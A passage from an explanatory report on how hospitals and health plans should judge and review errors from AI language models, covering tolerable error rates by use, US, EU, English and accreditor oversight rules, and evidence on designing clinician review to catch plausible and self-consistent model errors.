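Some case errors also repeat. If a model mistakes the billing time for the time of a dose whenever a hospital uses a particular template, a reviewer who accepts the mistake once will probably accept it again, so the catch rate for that hospital could be close to zero, whatever the average elsewhere. But once someone notices the error, the team can find and correct every instance.

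### Verdicts on eight uses

The table applies the five questions to eight common uses. The verdicts assume that the model is wrong a few percent of the time and that reviewers miss a substantial share of the errors.

| Use | Who acts on a wrong output | What could still stop it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening charts for internal improvement | Quality staff looking for patterns | Staff reread the records before changing care | Tolerates occasional errors if experts check a sample |
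| Publicly reported measures | Insurers, patients and the press | A second, independent abstraction | Tolerates very few; review every reported case |
| Feedback to a named clinician | The clinician, and perhaps her managers | The clinician can dispute it | Tolerates few; review every reported failure and keep the feedback private |
| Lists of patients overdue for care | Staff who send reminders | The patient, but only if wrongly listed | Tolerates unnecessary reminders but not missed patients |
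| Draft indicators | Experts who edit the draft | Tests on patients with known answers | The draft tolerates errors; the approved rule does not |
| Patient messages and discharge instructions | The patient, often alone at home | Often nothing | Does not tolerate errors about drugs, warning signs or follow-up |
| Dosing advice | The prescriber or nurse | A pharmacist or ordering software | Does not tolerate errors; the model should not set the dose |
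| Coverage denials | The insurer | An appeal, which few patients make | Does not tolerate wrong denials; the model should not deny care |

Internal charts that track rates tolerate occasional errors best, because false passes and false failures partly cancel out in a rate and nobody treats a patient based on a single entry. The team still needs to check a sample to learn the error rate. It should also keep the model and prompt the same while it follows a trend, or it may mistake a software change for a change in care.

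For publicly reported measures, an estimate of patient harm would be close to zero, but it would leave out the relevant harm, which is that a hospital receives the wrong payment or reputation. UCSD's sample for early 2022 had only 38 cases that counted toward its sepsis rate, so one wrong result would have moved the rate by 2.6 percentage points. With so few cases, experts can review them all, including those the model excluded.

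Before clinicians receive feedback, experts need to review only the failures the model reports. Suppose 900 of a hospital's 1,000 patients received every required step, and the model has the 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the earlier example. It will report 135 failures, 45 of them false, so experts can read those 135 records and skip the other 865. If they catch only half of the false failures, clinicians will still be unfairly criticized in about 22 or 23 cases. The feedback should therefore show the evidence and offer an easy way to reply. If managers want to use the results for bonuses or discipline, a second expert should also independently confirm each failure.

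A list of overdue patients can have two kinds of error, which should be judged separately. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 patients are overdue, and the model is wrong about 3% of each group. It sends unnecessary reminders to 210 people who are up to date and leaves out 90 who are overdue. Staff who review the list can find only the 210, because the other 90 aren't on it. It is safer to let the model add anyone to the list but require a coded test result or a person's confirmation before it removes anyone. Staff should also check the record before booking an invasive test, because a false reminder could lead to an unnecessary procedure.

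Experts can learn something even from a poor draft indicator, and its errors do no harm unless it is approved. Experts therefore still have to check and test every rule before approval, however few errors the model usually makes.

Patient messages are riskier than they sound. Physicians in the message simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, after which only the patient could have noticed the errors. In the CREOLA study, major fabrications were most common in the note's plan for treatment and follow-up, which is also the information a patient takes home. A model can still draft messages about appointment times or parking. For clinical instructions, software could insert the drug names, doses and warning signs from entries the clinician has already confirmed, so that the model never rewrites them.

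Errors in dosing advice can cause severe harm and leave very little time for correction. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on clinical advice more generally, using 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each possible action, and an error counted as potentially severe only if all three agreed. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

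Most of those cases were not about dosing, so the figures are only a rough guide. But if 2.9% of 10,000 answers contained a potentially severe error and reviewers caught 35% of those errors, about 190 would remain. Conventional software can use a verified formula to calculate a dose the same way every time. A model could help by finding the patient's weight and latest kidney test result, if a pharmacist confirms both in the record.

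Patients can appeal coverage denials, which is a safeguard against errors, but few do. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans that require approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. For every 1,000 denials, there were about 115 appeals and 93 reversals, and the other 885 denials stood without an appeal.

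A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was careless, since the doctor may have sent missing documents. The unappealed denials may have been sounder than the appealed ones. But if one in ten of them was wrong, that would be about 88 patients, nearly as many as the appeals helped. The figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI. Appeals are also rare in the newer data in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. The largest insurers denied 12% to 18% of standard requests, depending on the type of plan.

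A delay in approving care can hurt patients even when the approval eventually comes. Medicare is testing AI that decides in advance whether to pay for certain services. Federal officials say that such approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, but Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. These accounts don't include an error rate, but they show that people with no control over the tool suffer from its mistakes.

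An insurer, like a clinic with a list of overdue patients, can divide the work according to which errors do less harm. A wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. The model may therefore approve requests and gather evidence, but a clinician decides every possible denial from the record before seeing the model's recommendation. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the federal and state consumer protections that also apply.

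### Harm from uses that look safe

One objection to treating internal charts as tolerant of errors is that results meant as a private guide rarely stay private. A manager who has each department's monthly sepsis rate may start using it to set bonuses. A seven-point gap caused by a confusing note template, as in the earlier example, could then decide which department is paid more.

Errors can also cluster in one group of patients. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 records, 1,000 of which belong to patients who speak through an interpreter. If half the errors fall in that group, its error rate is 10%, compared with about 1% for everyone else. The overall rate of 2% looks acceptable, but if the model tends to overlook lapses in those patients' care, the hospital will believe they are doing well and focus its improvement work elsewhere.

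There is some evidence that models are less dependable where fairness is at stake. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found medical language models most reliable on tasks with clear rules, such as following a guideline, and unstable when a recommendation raised questions of equity between patients. According to the paper, such effects may go unnoticed without systematic auditing because they do not always look like errors. The problem may be smaller in chart reading, which is closer to the rule-based tasks, but a hospital can't know that without checking.

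This objection doesn't rule out internal charts, but it adds two conditions. The team has to compare error rates between groups of patients, with enough records from each group to detect a difference. It also has to answer the five questions again for any use in pay, rankings or public claims before the results are used that way.

### What refusing the tool leaves in place

Wu and colleagues argue that an imperfect model should be compared with what a hospital would use without it, which is also imperfect. In their test, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any model they evaluated. They also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each answered six cases. Physicians gave better answers with AI than with conventional resources only, although they often left out good suggestions and still scored below the leading models alone.

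Doing nothing is a weak standard, however, because a patient whose doctor has asked for a specialist's opinion will usually get one eventually. The fair comparison is with the process the tool would replace, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the CREOLA study, clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications than the model's but fewer omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.50 out of 5 for patient safety and the model's scored 4.06. The San Diego pilot found mistakes by both the model and the human abstractors.

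Accepting errors is most justified when the current alternative is no measurement. If a clinic has no list of overdue patients, all 3,000 in the earlier example go without a reminder, whereas a model that misses 3% of them would leave out 90. A clinic whose coded data already identify all but 60 would do worse by switching to the model, but it could use the model to search for those 60. Similarly, a somewhat inaccurate review of every sepsis case could reveal lapses that a hospital's small monthly sample would miss.

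The same argument is much weaker for dosing, because hospitals already have software and pharmacists to check doses. It also doesn't justify automatic denials. Human reviewers at insurers make mistakes and cause delays, but a model that is allowed only to approve requests can shorten the wait without refusing anyone care.

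## What regulators and accreditors require of human review

A hospital or health plan has to follow outside rules on human review even when it can accept the remaining errors in a particular use of AI. Most of these rules require that a qualified person either be able to check the output or make the final decision. None of the rules covered here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organization can comply with all of them while its reviewers miss most errors.

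### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The current version, issued on January 29, 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

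Software has to meet all four of these criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a test result, a discharge summary or a guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

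Under the first criterion, a model may read a radiologist's written report, but software that reads the scan itself is a device. The third criterion excludes advice to patients, so a tool that reminds a doctor that a patient is due for breast cancer screening can qualify for this exemption, but one that sends recommendations straight to the patient cannot. Under other policies, FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone.

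The second criterion affects rules that a model has drafted. FDA expects reference information to be accurate, independently verified and free of material omissions, so a hospital has both a regulatory and a clinical reason to link each rule to a passage in a named edition of a guideline.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who should use the software, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. For example, a tool that suggests referring a patient to a kidney specialist could give the doctor specific facts to check by naming the guideline edition, showing the two test results it used, and warning that it found no test from the past year.

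A language model's own account of its reasoning is less useful for this purpose. Ashoo points out that the model generates the explanation too, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. When ordinary software applies approved rules instead, the reviewer can see the logic that produced the recommendation.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software lets clinicians do, not whether they do it. In its guidance, FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it does not ask hospitals to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations.

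FDA does take automation bias into account when a decision is urgent. It reasons that people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may fall outside device regulation, but FDA would regulate one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

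In the 2022 version of the guidance, FDA also considered automation and time pressure under the third criterion. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that FDA removed that discussion, which lets more software avoid device status. But National Law Review notes that FDA now considers both factors under the fourth criterion, so urgent tools are still likely to count as devices.

FDA also says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Review is more important in these cases because the clinician has no alternative on the screen for comparison.

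### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

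The word "effectively" suggests that a reviewer's presence alone is not enough, but the Act does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch or require hospitals to test them with known errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed wrong advice. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for medical recommendations.

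Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including software that supports clinical decisions. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not covered by this rule. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency triage, decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, and the pricing of health insurance.

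These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk system | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market on the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley adds that a company may keep selling units of the same product model if the design stays materially the same. A developer that replaces the language model inside its product could lose this protection if regulators consider the change significant.

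The oversight duty may also change before it begins. The European Commission can limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases. Taylor Wessing also describes a December 2025 proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

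The European Union already places a weaker duty on any organization that uses AI. The organization must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Clinical safety standards in the English NHS

England has two standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that use their products. The 2018 editions were in force in 2025, but a hospital should check with NHS England whether they still are.

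Under these standards, each organization appoints a clinician as its safety officer, keeps a log of hazards, and writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. The standards come closer than the FDA guidance to requiring proof that review works. If a hospital names clinician review as its protection against wrong output, its safety case should include evidence that reviewers catch enough errors. The standards let the hospital decide how much evidence is enough.

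### Accreditation of US health plans

NCQA accredits health plans that cover more than 180 million Americans. In a webinar on its proposed AI standards, NCQA (2025) defined AI as machine-based systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions could influence patient care and services. The four proposed standards cover policies and training, governance, checks before use, and monitoring afterward.

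The first standard would have required each plan to define which uses it permits without a human in the loop. NCQA left most of those choices to the plans but ruled out letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. An appropriate clinical professional had to make that decision, and a specialist in the same or a similar field had to review appeals.

Plans would also have had to assess the risk of each use, monitor the AI against measurable targets, and investigate the causes of any shortcomings. They would have had to revalidate the AI after any modification, including a change in clinical guidelines. Revalidation could catch the faulty screening rule in the earlier example, provided the plan tested it on members near the new age limit. Plans could have decided how often to monitor, and they would have needed a process for telling members about critical errors.

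These requirements covered the AI's performance and did not include a separate test of the people reviewing it. In the first year, NCQA would have given plans points for submitting evidence, without scoring its content. It intended to use the first submissions to set scoring thresholds for 2028.

NCQA's next package of changes for 2027 was much narrower. *Overview of Proposed Updates to Health Plan Accreditation Standards* (2026), released for comment in June, contains only one AI requirement. In utilization management, where a plan decides whether care is necessary and whether to cover it, the plan would have to be able to explain AI output in each case, including the criteria and sources behind it.

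The June package does not mention the four broader standards, and NCQA's *2027 Health Plan Accreditation Summary of Questions for Public Comment* includes questions only about the one new requirement. NCQA may have dropped the broader standards or dealt with them separately. An NCQA vice president said at a 2026 conference that NCQA was building expectations for governance, transparency and monitoring into accreditation (RISE, 2026). A plan should therefore treat both versions as proposals until it has checked the final 2027 standards. NCQA scheduled their release for summer 2026, and they apply to surveys from July 1, 2027.

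The 2025 proposal would have required a plan to state where it needs a human reviewer, while the 2026 requirement would give that reviewer something to check. Neither would show how often the reviewer notices a wrong answer.

NCQA also runs a paid, voluntary program in which health plans compare their results from using AI in prior authorization, the approval that a plan requires before treatment. According to NCQA's *Prior Authorization*, participants will help write a guide to good practice that includes a framework for monitoring outcomes. The program could produce better evidence than a written policy, but accreditation does not require it.

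### Other accreditors

LeadingAge reports that CARF, which accredits aging-services providers among others, requires them to have written AI policies with measures to ensure human oversight and accountability. URAC, another US accreditor, offers a separate accreditation for organizations that use health AI. A URAC representative says in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* that URAC asks how an organization vets its tools, rates their risk, monitors them and handles feedback. A small clinic does not need the same procedures as a large academic hospital.

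The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, introduced an AI certification in 2026. Its leaders told Olsen (2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*) that they designed it for both large health systems and small rural clinics. Such certification can show that an organization has a process for overseeing AI, but a hospital needs its own data to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

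### Who is responsible when a reviewer misses an error

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians, published a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo quotes its central statement: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Under the policy, physicians are also accountable for any harm. They may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they must still justify their decisions. The policy is guidance for the state boards, because each makes its own disciplinary decisions.

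Critics consider this burden unrealistic given how many errors physicians miss. The policy assigns responsibility after something goes wrong, but it does not require a hospital to test the review beforehand or to give physicians enough time to do it.

Federal payers hold the organization responsible for the accuracy of its quality reporting. A hospital that submits quality data to CMS must attest each year that the data are accurate and complete, and CMS checks some hospitals' data against patient records. If a model misreads a dose time and the abstractor approves it, the hospital has still submitted incorrect data.

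Private Medicare plans are likewise responsible for their coverage decisions. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In 2024, CMS told plans that they could use algorithms to assist with decisions but had to consider each patient's circumstances.

WISeR, the Medicare trial of AI in prior authorization, also leaves the final decision to a person. NAIRO, a trade association for organizations that review disputed coverage decisions, cites the trial's design, a pledge by insurers and a growing number of state laws as support for this principle. NAIRO's members have a commercial interest in human review, but the principle is widely accepted. Leaving the decision to a person does not guarantee a careful review, because a clinician could formally make the decision after only glancing at the model's summary.

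### Applying the rules to two cases

Suppose a hospital uses a model to search the records of discharged sepsis patients for late antibiotics, and only its quality team sees the results. A second model reads a current patient's record and recommends a treatment to the doctor. The rules treat these uses very differently:

| Rule | Internal chart screen | Treatment recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Not a device if the hospital uses it only for retrospective quality work | Exempt if it meets all four criteria; a device if the decision is urgent |
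| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Generally does not apply | Applies from August 2, 2028 if the software needs outside assessment as a device |
| English NHS standards | Probably do not apply, because the screen does not affect direct care | Require a safety case |
| NCQA proposals | Do not apply to a hospital's internal work | Could apply if a health plan uses the tool to manage members' care or coverage |
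| Responsibility for a missed error | The hospital, if it reports the result | The physician who acts on the recommendation |

These rules leave nearly every decision about human review of the chart screen to the hospital. This is reasonable while staff use the screen's results only to look for patterns, but the hospital needs its own policy on using those results to judge individual physicians.

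The treatment tool's status depends on where and when doctors use it. A system like the Large Language Expert, which lists the tests a cancer patient needs before treatment, could be exempt in the United States if doctors have time to review the reasons for each test. It would probably be high-risk in the EU, where software that informs treatment decisions usually needs outside assessment.

Even within one country, whether a tool is regulated can depend on how urgent the decision is. FDA's examples of software it would not regulate include a tool that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The same tool would probably count as a device in an emergency department treating suspected sepsis, because the doctor has to act quickly.

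The chart screen could also become a device without any change to the model. If the hospital ran it on patients still in the emergency department and alerted doctors to missing antibiotics, those alerts would be urgent treatment advice. The hospital should therefore check the rules again whenever it changes who receives the output or how soon.

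## Designing the review step for uneven attention

Regulators and accreditors leave most details of the review step to the organization, so a hospital has to decide which outputs people check, who checks them and what reviewers see. Reviewers have limited time and miss plausible errors more often than odd ones, so the design should direct their attention where it helps most. Researchers have tested some of these choices with clinicians or patient records. Evidence for others comes from finance, literature reviews or general language tasks, and may not hold for medical records.

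### Choosing which outputs to review

Reviewing every output gives staff a chance to catch every error, and it suits small sets of important results, such as a hospital's monthly sepsis sample. With thousands of outputs, the same staff would have only seconds for each. Reviewing a random sample leaves most errors uncorrected, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model is wrong. Selecting outputs by risk uses the same hours on those most likely to be wrong or to cause harm, but it works only if the risk score identifies those outputs well.

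The chance of an error is harder to judge than the harm it would do, which a hospital can often work out from how the model's output will be used. When a model is used to find patients overdue for screening, for example, reviewers should start with the people it marked as up to date, because mistakes there do the most harm.

One way to estimate it is to track which kinds of answers experts overturn. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested this on records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini had to decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy or continued the existing one. The software grouped similar changes and estimated the chance that the model was wrong about each:

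chance of error = (answers overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (answers checked + 4)

The starting estimate of how likely clinicians are to overturn an answer depends on how consistently they decide that kind of case. Suppose it is 20% and is given the same weight as four reviewed answers. If clinicians have overturned 6 of 16 similar answers, the new estimate is (6 + 0.8) ÷ (16 + 4), or 34%. Clinicians then review the patients whose answers have the least support, and the estimates improve with each round.

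In simulations, clinicians using this method had to review 44.6% of patients to reduce the share with an uncorrected error to 5%, compared with 62.2% when patients were selected by the model's stated confidence and 81.9% when they were selected at random. The method worked because the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of changes. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes and only 5.4% of errors.

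All the researchers work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and they assumed in their simulation that every patient's record was correct after review. Even a perfect selection method had to send 29.8% of patients for review, which suggests that about a third of patients had an error at the start. If reviewers caught only half of those errors, about 17% of patients would still have one after everyone was reviewed.

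A model's apparent confidence is a particularly poor guide to its confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, used signals from the model's output to select 20% of answers for review. These answers included only 7% to 25% of the confident errors, whereas a random 20% would include about 20%. Methods based on the model's internal activity found 26% to 40%, but a hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot see this activity.

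### A week with 1,000 outputs and time to check 200

Suppose a hospital's model produces 1,000 outputs a week, 80 of them wrong. Reviewers have time to check 200 carefully, and they catch half of the errors in those. For 50 of the 80 wrong outputs, the model shows some sign of uncertainty, such as giving a different answer when asked again. The other 30 show no more sign of uncertainty than the correct outputs. The 200 outputs with the highest risk scores include 45 of the 50 errors that show uncertainty, but only 3 of the other 30.

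| How reviewers use the time | Errors in the outputs checked | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random 200 | 16 | 8 | 72 |
| Check the 200 with the highest risk scores | 48 | 24 | 56 |
| Check all 1,000 in a fifth of the time each, with the catch rate falling to 15% | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| Check the 200 with the highest scores when all 80 errors are confident | 8 | 4 | 76 |

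In this example, reviewers correct three times as many errors when they select items by risk as when they select them at random, if the risk score works. Hurried review of everything also corrects more errors than careful review of a random sample, but that depends on the assumed catch rate. If hurried reviewers caught fewer than 10% of errors, careful review of the random sample would correct more.

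Even a good score draws reviewers' attention away from confident errors. The 200 highest-scoring outputs include 3 of the 30 confident errors, while a random 200 would include about 6. Under these assumptions, the score is no better than random selection at finding errors overall once 70 of the 80 errors are confident.

The situation in the last row of the table could arise if a new note template caused the model to make the same wrong entry every time. Reviewers would then correct 4 errors a week instead of 24. A manager might conclude that the model had improved, although it was still making 80 errors.

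The hospital can guard against this by reserving some reviews for a random sample. For example, it could check the 150 highest-scoring outputs and a random 50 of the rest. If the top 150 include 40 errors, this split corrects about 21 errors a week, compared with 24 when the score selects all 200, but the random reviews let the hospital estimate how many errors the score misses. Among the other 850 outputs, 40 are wrong (4.7%) when the score works and about 74 (8.7%) when all the errors are confident. Fifty reviews are too few to detect that change in one week, but the hospital can combine the results from several weeks.

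### Choosing the reviewers

Assigning one reviewer to each output covers the most outputs, but individual reviewers make many mistakes. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to more than 40% when one person extracts data from published studies. Having two people extract the data independently reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. In that project, people corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels they rechecked, mainly because they had disagreed about the definition. A second reviewer can't fix an unclear definition, so the hospital should settle definitions before the review starts.

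A second reviewer also helps least with the errors that everyone finds hard. Doctors in the pediatric emergency trial caught 82% of unsupported additions and 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. If two such doctors reviewed the same text and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 97% of the additions but only 47% of the abbreviation errors. But their misses would probably overlap, especially if both had seen the same model answer first.

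Double review also halves the number of outputs that staff can check. In the weekly example, one reviewer per output corrects 8 errors in a random sample of 200 outputs. With two independent reviewers per output, staff could check a random sample of only 100. That sample would contain 8 errors, and the reviewers would catch at most 75% of them, or 6. Double review therefore makes more sense when each result has to be right, such as a publicly reported case or a failure that could lead to discipline.

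In a third arrangement, a nurse or trained abstractor reviews everything selected and sends difficult cases to a physician. This saves physicians' time and uses the abstractor's knowledge of the measure's definitions. A physician is better able to judge whether a kidney problem is new or whether the notes show that a doctor suspected an infection.

This process can miss plausible errors because they may not look difficult. If the abstractor accepts a billing time as the time of a dose, the physician never sees the case. UCSD's original process had three stages of human review, and mistakes still reached CMS. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which cases go to a physician, such as every exclusion that depends on clinical judgment, and by also sending the physician a few cases that the abstractor has approved.

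### Showing the source beside the answer

A reviewer who sees just the model's output can judge only whether it sounds right. To check whether a finding about a patient is true, she also needs the passage that supports it and a quick way to open the full record.

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* tested this arrangement with four reviewers: two residents, a more senior trainee and a medical student. Each abstracted 10 patients' records by hand and reviewed a model's answers for 10 others. The screen showed each answer with a timeline of notes, and one click opened the full note with the supporting text highlighted. Accuracy rose from 68% without the model's help to 89% with it, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The gains were largest for questions that required information from several notes.

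These results support the whole arrangement, but they don't show how much the highlighted passages contributed, because no group saw the model's answers without them. The study had only four reviewers, and its reference answers were imperfect. When independent reviewers agreed, the reference matched their answer 81% of the time.

A highlighted passage can also narrow the reviewer's attention, as the billing entry could in the invented sepsis case. The screen should therefore show other entries that might answer the same question, such as every recorded time for the antibiotic.

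### Reading the record before the model's answer

If the reviewer reads the record and writes down her own answer before seeing the model's, the model cannot influence her answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; preprint of a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments testing whether this order matters in skin diagnosis, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians.

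Each physician diagnosed 12 skin images, with AI suggestions that were right about 79% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and others to see it from the start. They also varied the explanation. Some physicians saw only the suggestion and the AI's confidence, while others also saw a highlighted image, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

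Xu and colleagues called a physician "deferential" if her final answers were correct only in cases where the AI was also correct. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. The lead author describes this as a form of automation bias in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from his department, Columbia DBMI. In their preprint, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

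The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it first appears. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. The measure of deference is also crude, because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A physician who found those cases difficult could count as deferential without having followed the AI.

Xu and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions barely reduced physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to the physicians' expertise. But without AI, physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

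Another randomized trial slightly favors showing the AI's answer first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% with AI as a first opinion, 82% with AI as a second opinion, and 75% with only conventional resources. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% on its own, so following it usually helped.

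These trials measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients, whereas an abstractor's job is partly to catch the model's mistakes. An abstractor's answer is more valuable for this if they write it before seeing the model's, because it provides an independent comparison, but working this way takes longer. If reviewing the model's answers takes 3.6 minutes and working from the record takes 9.4, the time for 200 ordinary reviews would cover only about 77 from the record.

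A hospital could use the slower method for its random sample and for the few fields where plausible errors matter most. In a sepsis case, for example, the reviewer could enter the time of the first antibiotic before seeing the model's answer, then check the simpler fields with the model's answers visible.

### Warning reviewers about doubtful answers

A warning can tell reviewers when to be more careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI evaluated six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

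One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a "nudge", a prompt meant to influence behavior without restricting choice. It consisted of a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a red, yellow or green traffic light. The rating for each case averaged ratings from three other language models of different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same research group, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the nudge may offset a useful part of that loss. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants, so the comparison is rough.

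The trial scored physicians' reasoning, and the score does not show how many of the planted errors they caught. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so either one could account for the gain. A hospital that copies the traffic light needs to know how often it shows green for a wrong answer, because a false green light could make reviewers less careful than they would be with no light.

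### Why repeated answers can share an error

Software can run a model several times and take the majority answer, as the San Diego sepsis trial did with three runs. This works well against random mistakes. If each run is wrong 8% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, at least two of three runs will be wrong only about 1.8% of the time. But if a note template leads the model to use the billing time, all three runs may return the same wrong answer, 12:25, and the vote won't catch the error.

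Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors using general knowledge and science questions. They asked each question 15 more times and counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. They then tested a method that treats varied answers as a warning sign, measuring how well it ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between runs, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

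Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) points to a related problem in its medical case study, where models that applied concepts more consistently were more prone to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

Asking the same model to reconsider may not help either. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model screened research papers for reviews of drugs and expressed uncertainty about 22% of them on average. When the researchers gave it extra information about those papers and asked again, it never changed its decision.

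### Flags for disagreement between models

Using different models can reveal some of the errors that one model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made a self-consistent error, a model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Disagreement also worked well as a flag in medical transcription. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, ran eight speech recognition systems on 50 recordings of medical teaching. Flagging the words on which six or fewer systems agreed caught 93.7% of the errors and marked 28.6% of the words for review. They chose this threshold after seeing the results, one person checked the transcripts, and none of the recordings was of a patient visit. Disagreement may also miss more errors with language models, which may all pick the same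 wrong time from a confusing note, whereas speech systems may mishear different words.

Agreement between models is a more reliable sign of correctness for simple facts than for judgments. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on extracting 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. All four agreed on 45.6% of the answers, and 95.3% of those were correct after allowing for differences in wording. When scoring required matching wording, unanimous answers were correct 96.6% of the time for simple items but only 38.1% for the most complex ones.

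Sanlier and colleagues estimated that automatically accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking answers on which three models agreed would cut review effort by about 59%. This suggests that quality teams could use agreement between models to reduce their review of simple facts, while people still decide questions such as whether a clinician suspected an infection. A hospital would need to confirm the result on patient records, because the study used published papers.

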